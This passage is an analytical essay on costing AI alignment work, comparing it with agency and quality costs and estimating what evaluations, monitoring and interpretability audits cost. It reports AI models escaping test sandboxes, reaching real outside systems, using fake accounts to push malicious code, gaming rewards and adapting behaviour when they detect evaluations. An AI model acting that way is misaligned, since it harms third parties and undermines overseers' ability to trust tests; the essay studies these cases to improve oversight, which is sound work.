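Economists have studied a similar problem in companies for half a century. A *Harvard Business Review* article quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls AI alignment "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". A principal, such as a company's owners, delegates decisions to an agent, such as its manager, who will not always act in the principal's interests. Jensen and Meckling defined the cost of this arrangement as

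agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to watch and control the agent. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, for example by promising to have the accounts audited. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions are not the best for the principal.

Leaving out residual loss can make a fall in agency cost look like a rise. Suppose a firm would be worth $100 million if its manager served the owners perfectly at no cost. Without monitoring, the manager's perks reduce its value to $80 million, so the agency cost is $20 million. The owners then spend $5 million on audits, which cut the loss from perks to $5 million. The firm is now worth $90 million and the agency cost is $10 million. Counting only monitoring would show a rise from zero to $5 million, even though the agency cost had halved.

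The broad alignment tax includes the cost of verification but not residual risk, so a developer that checks its system looks worse than one that does not. Anyone who reports the broad tax should therefore report the residual risk alongside it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this trade-off to AI agents. If *a* is the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, then

cost per action = review cost × (1 − *a*) + harm × *a* × (1 + β*a*)

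where harm is the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β reflects how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Suppose that the harm is 80% of the cost of a review. If errors do not spread, it is cheapest to review nothing. If β is 1.5, it is cheapest to review about 92% of actions. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment, so the numbers are only illustrative.

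The comparison fails for building cost. Jensen and Meckling's owners hire a manager who already has certain tastes, whereas an AI developer shapes the aims of the system it will later rely on. Agency cost has no separate category for that shaping. The nearest equivalent is incentive pay, which Jensen and Meckling include in monitoring along with budget limits and operating rules. Their monitoring therefore covers both making the agent behave and finding out whether it does, and the dispute over the alignment tax is about whether to separate the two.

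AI agents also differ from managers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay is useless and only monitoring and built-in constraints remain. Many people who worry about misalignment would dispute that premise because they fear a system could acquire its own aims. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that an artificial agent can change after delegation, so what the principal learned about it at the start may stop being true.

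Agency costs and the costs of misaligned AI may also fall on different people. In Jensen and Meckling's theory, investors foresee the manager's perks and pay less for their shares. An owner-manager who sells part of the firm therefore bears the whole agency cost and has a strong reason to keep it low. Misaligned AI could harm people who have no contract with the developer and so can't pay it less to account for the risk.

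Finally, agency cost is measured against an ideal in which the agent obeys perfectly at no expense. Jensen and Meckling warned against calling a real firm wasteful just because it falls short of that ideal. The alignment tax, by contrast, is measured against a careless project that could really exist.

### The comparison with quality cost

Manufacturers keep building and checking apart more carefully. ASQ's *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, a guide from a professional association for quality management, divides the cost of quality into four:

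- Prevention covers work that avoids defects, such as planning and training.
- Appraisal covers measurement and checking, including verification and audits.
- Internal failure covers defects found before delivery, such as scrap and rework.
- External failure covers defects found by customers.

Firms add up prevention, appraisal and failure costs because spending on one can save money on another. *The relationship between quality and quality cost for a manufacturing company* (2004) found that failure costs were lower when combined spending on prevention and appraisal was higher. A manager who saw only the cost of appraisal might cut it and pay more for returns.

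The table shows roughly where the costs of an AI project would fall in the two older schemes.

| Cost in an AI project | Quality accounting | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training a system to have the intended aims | Prevention | No separate heading |
| Evaluations and interpretability audits | Appraisal | Monitoring |
| Retraining a model that failed a check | Internal failure | No separate heading |
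| Harm after release | External failure, if the firm pays | Residual loss, if the principal bears it |

Quality accounting fits the alignment tax more closely because it separates prevention from appraisal and still produces a total. But the failure costs it counts are mostly those the firm itself bears, such as the repairs, warranty claims, complaints and returns that ASQ lists. The worst failures of an AI system could harm people who were never its customers, and the developer cannot undo that harm.

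Appraisal is also easier in a factory, where an inspector compares a part with an agreed specification and the part does not behave differently when measured. Alignment has no complete specification, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Even in manufacturing, listing quality costs separately does not guarantee that people understand them. In a 2025 survey cited by ASQ, only 31% of respondents felt they fully understood how quality costs affected their organisation's finances.

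The cost of quality and the alignment tax also have different baselines. Quality Magazine defines the cost of quality as any cost the firm would not have incurred "if quality were perfect". That would include ordinary product testing, which the alignment tax leaves out because a careless rival would do it too. Adding failure costs to the alignment tax would also mean subtracting the rival's failure costs. If those were large enough, the tax would be negative, and alignment would leave whoever bore the losses better off.

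### Changing the mix without changing the total

Pinter's economic model, in which AI agents divert some of their firms' capacity to an unauthorised task, gives another reason for separate lines. An agent values its firm's profit, but it also values a score from that task. Owners can reduce the weight the agent gives to that score by paying for verification. If the intensity of verification is *s*, the weight falls by a factor of e^(−*s*), and the cost is

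verification cost = κ*s*² ÷ 2

where κ determines how expensive verification is. Doubling the intensity quadruples the cost. Pinter's example is a software firm that uses hidden tests, which make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that only appears to work.

If all firms verify more and keep the same AI capacity, their agents do less of the unauthorised task and more useful work. This makes workers more valuable to firms, and because the number of workers is fixed, wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so agents shift partly back to the unauthorised task. Each owner chose how much verification to buy assuming that wages would not change, and so expected a larger benefit than firms get when they all verify more.

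If diversion carried no risk of a common loss, owners would buy too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would raise human welfare. The risk of a common loss is a reason for more verification, because less diversion makes the loss less likely, which also makes useful work more rewarding for the agents. Extra verification could therefore be good or bad overall.

A different result follows if firms pay for the extra verification by buying slightly less AI capacity. Starting from the mix that owners would choose for themselves, the two changes offset each other: each agent has less capacity but diverts a smaller share of it. The amount of useful work stays almost the same, so wages barely move and the effect that spoiled the previous plan is negligible. The lost capacity comes out of diversion, which makes the common loss less likely and useful work more rewarding for the agents. Diversion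 therefore falls by slightly more than capacity does, and welfare rises. (If there were no common risk, the shift would bring no gain.)

In Pinter's numerical example, firms choose a capacity of about 1.196 units and a verification intensity of about 0.812, and agents divert about 0.443 units, or 37% of the capacity. His formulas imply that if firms raised the intensity by 0.01 and funded the increase by cutting capacity, capacity would fall by about 0.0054 units and diversion by about 0.0055, so useful work would rise very slightly.

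Firms spend the same amount in total before and after this shift, so a single total would not show the improvement. A ratio could be misleading. In the numerical example, verification costs about 37% as much as capacity. If firms raise the intensity to 0.832 without changing their combined spending, the ratio rises to about 39%, and a reader who took that ratio for a tax would think things had got worse. An account should therefore report verification and the baseline as separate dollar amounts. It should also state what the developer gave up to pay for the verification, because an extra dollar spent on it may do more good if it comes out of AI capacity than if the firm adds it to its budget.

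The model supports this conclusion only for small changes in a simplified economy. Its "verification" also does more than establish whether an agent is behaving well, because the hidden tests change what the agent does. In this model, an audit that left the agent's behaviour unchanged would be a cost with no benefit. Pinter's verification is therefore partly a building cost, and an account that lists building and verification separately would have to divide it between them.

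## Sorting costs that would be paid anyway or that serve two purposes

An account that lists the costs of building, checkability and verification separately needs a rule for assigning each expense to a category. Invoices aren't enough to do this, because one contract with a testing firm might cover product tests that any developer would run, examples that later go into training, and a search for hidden aims.

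A workable procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract whatever the baseline project would have paid too.
2. Ask whether each remaining expense would be worthless to someone who already knew that the system was aligned. If it would, it is a verification cost in a broad sense. If not, it is a building cost.
3. Take out of the broad verification costs whatever went on making the system easier to check, and list that as checkability cost.

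### What a careless developer would buy

A careless developer still pays for the tests its customers demand, such as tests of whether the model follows instructions, gets facts right and handles heavy traffic. Some of these tests look just like alignment evaluations. For example, a customer will leave if a coding agent deletes their files, whether or not misalignment was the cause, so even a careless developer would look for the fault.

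The amount of testing matters as well as the kind. Suppose a careful developer runs 10,000 simulated tasks to see whether its agent deletes files, and a careless one would have run 2,000. Only the additional 8,000 count toward the tax. The careless project is usually hypothetical, so the 2,000 is an estimate. A company's testing budgets for earlier, simpler products can help with that estimate, although customers probably expect more testing of a system that acts on its own.

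### Checks that the law requires of every competitor

A developer can be careless about alignment and still obey the law, so the baseline should include whatever the law requires of every competitor. Three American states now have laws on the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026.

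The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance. All three require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

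Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with its duties under the law, such as following its own framework. The law does not require anyone to certify that a model is aligned. If a framework promises a particular evaluation, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran it, but the developer could still get a clean report if the model hid its aims during the evaluation.

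The Illinois law also leaves much of the framework's content to the developer. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, but the law doesn't specify how many tests to run or what level of confidence to reach. A careless developer could promise little, keep its promise and pass the audit. The amount to subtract from the alignment tax is therefore the cost of the minimum framework that would satisfy the law, plus the cost of auditing it. If a careful developer promises fifty evaluations in its framework, the law requires it to run all fifty, but the cost of those beyond the minimum still belongs in its alignment tax because its rivals never promised them.

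New York has a further charge that belongs wholly in the baseline, because a large developer owes the same amount whether or not its models are aligned. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, published by Public.Law, the developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a required share.

Companies still have to pay for a legal duty after it is subtracted from the tax. Suppose one of two similar rivals voluntarily buys a $6 million audit. If a new law makes both of them buy it, the first company is no longer at a $6 million disadvantage, but the two together now spend $12 million on audits instead of $6 million. The tax after the subtraction is useful for forecasting whether the careful company will fall behind, but an estimate of what society spends on assurance has to include the compulsory part, which is therefore worth recording separately.

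The handicap disappears only if the law covers the rivals that matter. In all three states, the heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws also define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. In Illinois the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning, and IRMI gives the same figure for New York.

A very capable model can fall below that threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models did, including some that advanced the frontier, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. The disclosed figure also covers the later stages of training, according to a forum comment by backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A developer that trains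 less efficiently could therefore bear legal costs that a more efficient rival would avoid for an equally capable model.

Some rivals may also prefer to risk a fine. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation. Breaking the law can have other consequences for a company, but where compliance costs much more than the fine, it is unsafe to assume that every competitor has paid for it.

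A cost that all competitors pay can still burden some more than others. A $6 million audit adds 0.6% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 3% to the cost of a $200 million one.

Delay could become a shared cost in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In response, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), published comparable data on Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If all the leading companies kept to such limits, waiting for better monitoring would delay them all without putting any of them behind the others. But each company would decide for itself whether to commit, so one that declined could still gain by going ahead.

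### What would be worthless to someone who already knew

After setting aside the baseline, one can identify verification costs by imagining an infallible adviser who can tell whether any finished model is aligned, but not why or how to fix it. The adviser shares each verdict with the developer and everyone else whose agreement the developer needs, such as customers and regulators. The verification costs, including any checkability cost, are the expenses the developer would then cancel.

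Developers often pay for verification to convince other people, so those people need to see the results. A company that was already certain its model was aligned might still need a safety case to persuade a customer, and the cost of writing one would still be a verification cost.

The cost of legal duties has to be subtracted before the thought experiment, because the adviser couldn't remove those duties. An Illinois developer would have to hire its auditor even if everybody knew its models were aligned, so running the thought experiment first would make the audit look like a building cost.

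**Human feedback.** Many developers pay people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. Those ratings are a building cost, because even with the adviser available, the model might never have become aligned without them. Ratings that the developer sets aside to check whether the training worked are a verification cost, because the adviser could have supplied the answer. Other ratings serve only to make the product pleasant to use, and a careless developer would have paid for those too.

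A single labelling contract can include baseline, building and verification costs. Suppose a developer buys a million ratings at $10 each. It uses 600,000 to make the model more useful to customers, 300,000 to make it more honest than customers would insist on, and 100,000 to test its honesty. Then $6 million belongs in the baseline, $3 million is building cost and $1 million is verification cost.

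**Tests whose failures lead to retraining.** If a test shows that a model lies about its mistakes and the developer retrains it, the retraining is a building cost, because the adviser would have called for it too. The test is harder to classify. If it only revealed that something was wrong, it is a verification cost, because the adviser would have made it unnecessary. If it also showed what was wrong, or produced transcripts used in the retraining, the developer would have had to pay for that part even with the adviser.

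When one test serves both building and verification, a reasonable rule is to count as building cost whatever the developer would have spent on the diagnosis and the transcripts if it had already known that the model was misaligned. The rest is verification cost. Suppose the test cost $5 million and the developer could have got equally useful training examples for $2 million. Then $2 million is building cost and $3 million is verification cost. If the examples would have cost $5 million or more by any other route, the full cost of the test is building cost.

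Sometimes the developer throws away a model that failed inspection, an expense that worried Hubinger. A comparison with the adviser shows how much of this expense is due to the inspection. Suppose half of all training runs produce an aligned model, and inspectors never pass a misaligned model but can clear only half of the aligned ones because the rest are too opaque to judge. One run in four then yields a usable model, so the developer needs four runs on average. With the adviser's help it would need two, and a careless developer would need one. At $10 million a run, the second run adds $10 million to the building cost, and the third and fourth add $20 million to the verification cost. The developer's accounts would not show this division, because nobody knows which of the rejected models were aligned. The developer has to estimate it from how often its inspectors reject models that are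 known to be aligned.

**Monitoring during use.** *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering, to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking (gaming the measure that scores the work). This includes monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. If the adviser vouched for the model throughout its use, this kind of monitoring would be worthless, so it is a verification cost. A monitor that also catches fraud by customers would still have some value, and a careless developer might have bought it just to catch fraud.

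The cost of monitoring grows as people use the model more, unlike the cost of a test before release. The developer can also choose how much to spend on each answer. OpenAI found that monitors generally became more accurate when they reasoned for longer, and that their accuracy rose faster with extra reasoning when they could read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions and answers. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". The model's replies revealed little, but its reasoning before those replies gave the monitor more evidence. Asking these questions is also a verification cost, because it leaves the original answer unchanged and adds computing costs only when someone wants a closer look.

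### What developers give up to make checking easier

A developer may also change the system to help whoever has to check it. The change would be pointless if the developer had the adviser, so the second step keeps these expenses along with those of verification. The third step separates the two according to whether the money changed the system or how it runs, or paid for examining it. Such a change often means losing accuracy or forgoing a saving, so there may be no invoice for it.

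#### The legibility tax

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, measured a sacrifice of accuracy. They trained a language model to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, were slower and less accurate with these solutions than with those the model had written before the training.

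The researchers then trained a smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it was told to be "helpful" and with wrong ones when it was told to be "sneaky". After each round they trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest deceptions, and the verifiers became harder to fool.

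By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax and cite Leike's post on alignment taxes for the idea. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the helpful prover's accuracy as 60% and the other prover's as 80%, a tax of 20 percentage points.

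Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this figure may be too high. Their prover had to use the same text to work out an answer and to justify it, and they suggested that a second model could write the justification instead.

Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single prover, trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues', was right 22.3% of the time. Using a separate translator thus reduced the loss of accuracy from 34.7 percentage points to 0.1.

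The improvement is large, but some of it may have another cause. Kim and Lee note that their single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could account for much of its poor score. They ran no tests with people, so it is unclear how much easier the translations are for a person to check. The translator also has to write a second solution to every problem, so some of the tax has probably shifted from lost accuracy to extra computation.

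Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, so a faithful translation could be a valid proof that bears no resemblance to how the solver found the answer. That is enough for someone checking the mathematics, but an alignment auditor would learn little from it about what the solver was trying to do.

#### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's monitorability tax, described in December 2025, is closer to what an alignment auditor needs, because it is about how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, including misbehaviour, from its reasoning. OpenAI tested this with 13 evaluations in 24 simulated environments. In some evaluations, researchers changed the model's situation and checked whether a monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the model had taken to solve a problem, or predict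 a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated.

To measure the tax, researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by up to a hundredfold. They then trained all the models further on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared how easy models of equal ability were to monitor.

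OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for two quantities. One is the extra computing power that a small, more easily monitored model needs to match a large one. The other is the ability a developer gives up by spending a fixed amount of extra computing power on running the small model for longer instead of letting the large model reason more. OpenAI calls this loss of ability small but gives no single figure for it. An account should include only one of these quantities, because listing both the lost ability and the computing power needed to recover it would count the same loss twice.

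The comparison used only one training run per model, and one model in the series was noticeably out of line with the others. OpenAI also left out the extra time customers would wait for the small model to finish, which could be a real drawback in products that have to respond quickly.

#### Savings that a developer turns down

Developers can save computing power by training a model to reason more briefly, but the shorter text may leave out what a monitor needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the model GPT-OSS-120B this way. Another AI model rated how complete and understandable its reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. The combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of difficult science questions.

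Further training, which rewarded reasoning that revealed more about the coming answer, recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the savings. The trade-off was worse on a set of competition mathematics problems, where the training recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the savings.

If a careless developer would have shortened the reasoning, the savings a careful developer forgoes by not shortening it are a checkability cost, as is the cost of the further training. The same applies to OpenAI's policy, described by Guan and colleagues, of trying not to put strong training pressure directly on its models' chains of thought. OpenAI gives up whatever improvement that pressure would have brought, which would be hard to estimate without applying the pressure.

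### An invented ledger

Suppose the baseline project would cost $1,000 million up to the day of release. The careful developer records these costs, all of them invented:

- $50 million for alignment training.
- $20 million for extra training that keeps the model's reasoning readable.
- $30 million for evaluations, audits and a safety case.
- $40 million for releasing the model late.

The $30 million includes $8 million of tests that a careless developer would also have run. Half of the delay came from the alignment training and half from waiting for test results.

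The first step is to subtract the $8 million, because the $1,000 million already includes it. Even with the adviser's help, the developer would have needed the alignment training and faced the delay it caused, so those are building costs. All the other expenses would have been worthless to someone who knew that the model was aligned. Of these, the $20 million for readable reasoning paid for a change to the model, so it is a checkability cost, and the rest is verification cost.

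| Expense ($ million) | Total | In the baseline | Building | Checkability | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Readable reasoning | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Evaluations, audits and safety case | 30 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Delay | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Sum** | **140** | **8** | **70** | **20** | **42** |
| **Share of baseline** | | | **7%** | **2%** | **4.2%** |

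The narrow tax is 7%. Checkability adds 2% and verification adds 4.2%, so the broad tax is 13.2%. A developer that counted only its payments to testers and auditors would miss the waiting time, which is nearly half of the verification cost.

The ledger stops at release, so it leaves out monitoring during use. Suppose the model costs $300 million a year to run and monitoring adds $12 million. Adding only the monitoring cost to the ledger would raise the broad tax from 13.2% to 14.4%. If the baseline also includes a year of running the model, the broad tax is $144 million on $1,300 million, or 11.1%. Monitoring has made the project more expensive, but the percentage is below 13.2% because the baseline has grown proportionally more than the extra cost.

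### Entries that a critic could move

Much of this sorting depends on judgement, so a critic could accept every amount in the ledger and still calculate a different tax. Each row of the next table makes one change to the original ledger. The careful project costs $1,132 million in every row, so moving an expense into the baseline raises the baseline and lowers the extra cost by the same amount.

| Critic's claim | Baseline ($ million) | Narrow tax | Broad tax |
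|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 7.0% | 13.2% |
| $25 million of the alignment training was human feedback that any developer would buy to make its model pleasant to use | 1,025 | 4.4% | 10.4% |
| A careless developer would also have kept the reasoning readable, because customers like to follow it | 1,020 | 6.9% | 11.0% |
| The law required $6 million of the audits | 1,006 | 7.0% | 12.5% |
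| $15 million of the wait for test results would have happened anyway, because the data centre was not ready | 1,015 | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| $10 million of the evaluations supplied examples for retraining | 1,000 | 8.0% | 13.2% |
| A careless developer would have skipped the $8 million of tests | 992 | 7.1% | 14.1% |

The dispute over retraining is the only one that doesn't change the broad tax, since it moves money from verification to building. Disputes about the baseline matter more. If the critic is right about all four items (the human feedback, the readable reasoning, the legal duties and the data centre), the baseline rises to $1,066 million and the broad tax falls to 6.2%, less than half the original figure.

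A developer that wants its method's alignment tax to look small therefore has a reason to assume that even a careless rival would take many precautions. A reader can guard against this by asking for a description of the baseline project, including the tests it would run and the laws it would obey, before looking at the percentage.

The critic's claim about readable reasoning is easy to confuse with a different claim, that the developer could have saved the $20 million. Without readable reasoning, the auditors would have had less evidence. If they had then needed another $35 million of tests to reach the same confidence, dropping the $20 million expense would have raised the broad tax from 13.2% to 14.7%.

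## What evaluations and interpretability audits cost and what they establish

In the invented ledger, evaluations, audits and a safety case cost $30 million, of which $8 million is in the baseline and $22 million is verification cost. Real budgets are harder to find, because developers publish a lot about how they test their models but very little about what the testing costs. An estimate therefore has to start from the work that testing involves.

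### From a feared behaviour to a failure rate

An evaluation begins with the choice of a worrying behaviour to test for. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) chose escape from a sandbox, the isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Their employer, Anthropic, had good reason to worry about this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills.

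Choosing which behaviour to test takes almost no effort, but a developer needs many tests, because a test for sandbox escapes doesn't show whether a model lies to its users. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to nearly fifty pages. It includes a review of the training data, an automated audit of the model's behaviour, tests of honesty, and a discussion of how far to trust the assessment itself.

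Staff then have to build the scenarios and secure the environment that contains them. Siren, the test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe, uses 26 deliberately flawed sandboxes. Each scenario gives the model a routine job and leaves something helpful outside the sandbox, such as a file, credentials or a simulated internet service. According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, the instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to. The flawed sandboxes sit inside a hardened one, so that a model that escapes does no real damage.

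Running the trials is cheap by comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) the model reads and $40 per million it writes. If the model reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000 in an average trial, the trial costs $4.80, and running each of Siren's roughly 1,700 scenarios ten times costs about $82,000. The developer's own cost is presumably lower than its list price. The trials need not take long, because they can run in parallel.

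Another model can grade most of the transcripts, though people should reread some. For Siren, a grader has to distinguish a model that reached outside its sandbox from one that used what it found there, and then decide whether the model had any reasonable grounds for thinking its actions were allowed. Careful graders could disagree about that second judgement.

Finally, someone has to investigate the hits, since each may be a misaligned act, an honest misunderstanding or a fault in the test. The table gives the cost of the whole procedure under invented assumptions, including a staff rate of $200 an hour.

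| Step | Invented assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the scenarios | Three engineers for four months | $400,000 |
| Running the trials | 17,000 trials at $4.80 | $82,000 |
| Grading | A model reads every transcript; people reread 340 of them | $25,000 |
| Investigating hits | Two hours on each of 510 hits | $204,000 |
| **Total** | | **$711,000** |

Staff account for about 87% of this total. Subtracting the baseline from the ledger's $30 million leaves $22 million, enough to pay for about thirty evaluations of this size.

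A developer can reuse the scenarios, and Anthropic now runs Siren on each new Claude model before deployment. In the invented example, testing a second model would cost $311,000, less than half as much as testing the first.

Investigations can also grow far beyond the test that prompted them. Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, and staff found the fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

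If each of those reviews took 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, which are again invented figures, the whole job would cost about $1.7 million at the list price of Mythos 5.2, and less with a cheaper model. The time taken is easier to establish. Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July and published the results of the wider search on 9 September, nearly six weeks later.

### Three rates for Claude Mythos 5.2

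Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

These rates probably come from Siren, and they seem to belong between two other rates that 杨 reports. The table shows them on one scale. "Newest models" means Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 family.

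| What the model did | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Reached outside the sandbox, or tried to | Newest models 21–32% |
| Used what it found there | Mythos 5 39%; Opus 5.5 3.3%; Mythos 5.2 3.1% |
| Used it without reasonable grounds for thinking it was allowed | Mythos 5 25.8%; Mythos 5.1 12.7%; newest models 0.6–1.6% |

A developer could therefore truthfully report a failure rate of about 25% or about 1% for its newest models, depending on which behaviour it measures. Anyone who quotes such a rate should name the behaviour.

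The fall from 39% to 3.1% is much too large to be chance. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% could be chance, since it would amount to only three or four scenarios in a test of 1,700. These figures are good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in this kind of situation, but they are no evidence that it behaves better than Opus 5.5.

The rates don't predict how often a model will misbehave in real jobs. The testers pushed the rates up by making every scenario tempting and by switching off the safeguards that Anthropic's products normally have. Most real jobs offer no way out of the sandbox and nothing worth taking. However, the scenarios cover only the temptations that somebody thought of.

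Anthropic has also not fully established the reason for the improvement, though it thinks that training on examples of respecting boundaries may have helped. In a different set of tests, both Anthropic and UK AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

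### How suspicion raises the price

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Testing could cost much more if a misaligned model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because the developer would need more trials to catch it. If the model never suspects a test and misbehaves in half of all trials, three trials give the developer an 87.5% chance of catching it at least once. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials and misbehaves in half of the rest, it misbehaves in only 2% of all trials, and the developer needs 103 trials for the same chance.

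At $4.80 a trial, the extra hundred trials would cost only $480. But the calculation assumes that each trial has an independent chance of deceiving the model. If all the scenarios share some giveaway, such as a company whose staff have no email history, a model that detects it once will probably detect it every time, and further trials add almost no evidence. The developer then has to build better scenarios, which is the most expensive step in the hypothetical budget.

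OpenAI has run into the same problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software builders to give their test environments realistic tool responses and data, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. A more capable model may still recognize a realistic scenario as a test even if its predecessor did not, in which case the developer loses the savings from reusing it.

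The 96% figure does not show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. A model could suspect a test every time and still act as it would elsewhere, in which case its awareness would add nothing to the cost of verification. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring this effect. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model's awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts the score was high enough to indicate that awareness was linked to a concrete choice or action, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

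As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness of being tested had on the model's behaviour. A developer could measure this effect by running pairs of scenarios that differ only in how artificial they look. This would double the number of trials, but a small difference between the pairs would give the developer more reason to trust its other results.

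A model that suspects it is being tested can also look less safe than it is. In Anthropic's four incidents, the evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes nothing around it is real may break into a system it would otherwise leave alone.

The real world is the most convincing test scenario, but testing there can do real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

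UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after nine bad runs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made first: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs them. Several AISI teams worked on these changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI reported the incident on 4 August and could resume most evaluation work only around 1 October, about eight weeks later.

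Those runs and the other incidents were still informative, although Anthropic had not set up any of the tests to measure alignment. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for the study summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and they disagreed over whether evidence from honeypots, which are scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving, is meaningful at all. If the sceptics are right, a developer that doubles its spending on honeypots will get a more precise estimate of how often the model misbehaves in them, but hardly any more confidence that it is aligned.

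### Searching a model for a hidden objective

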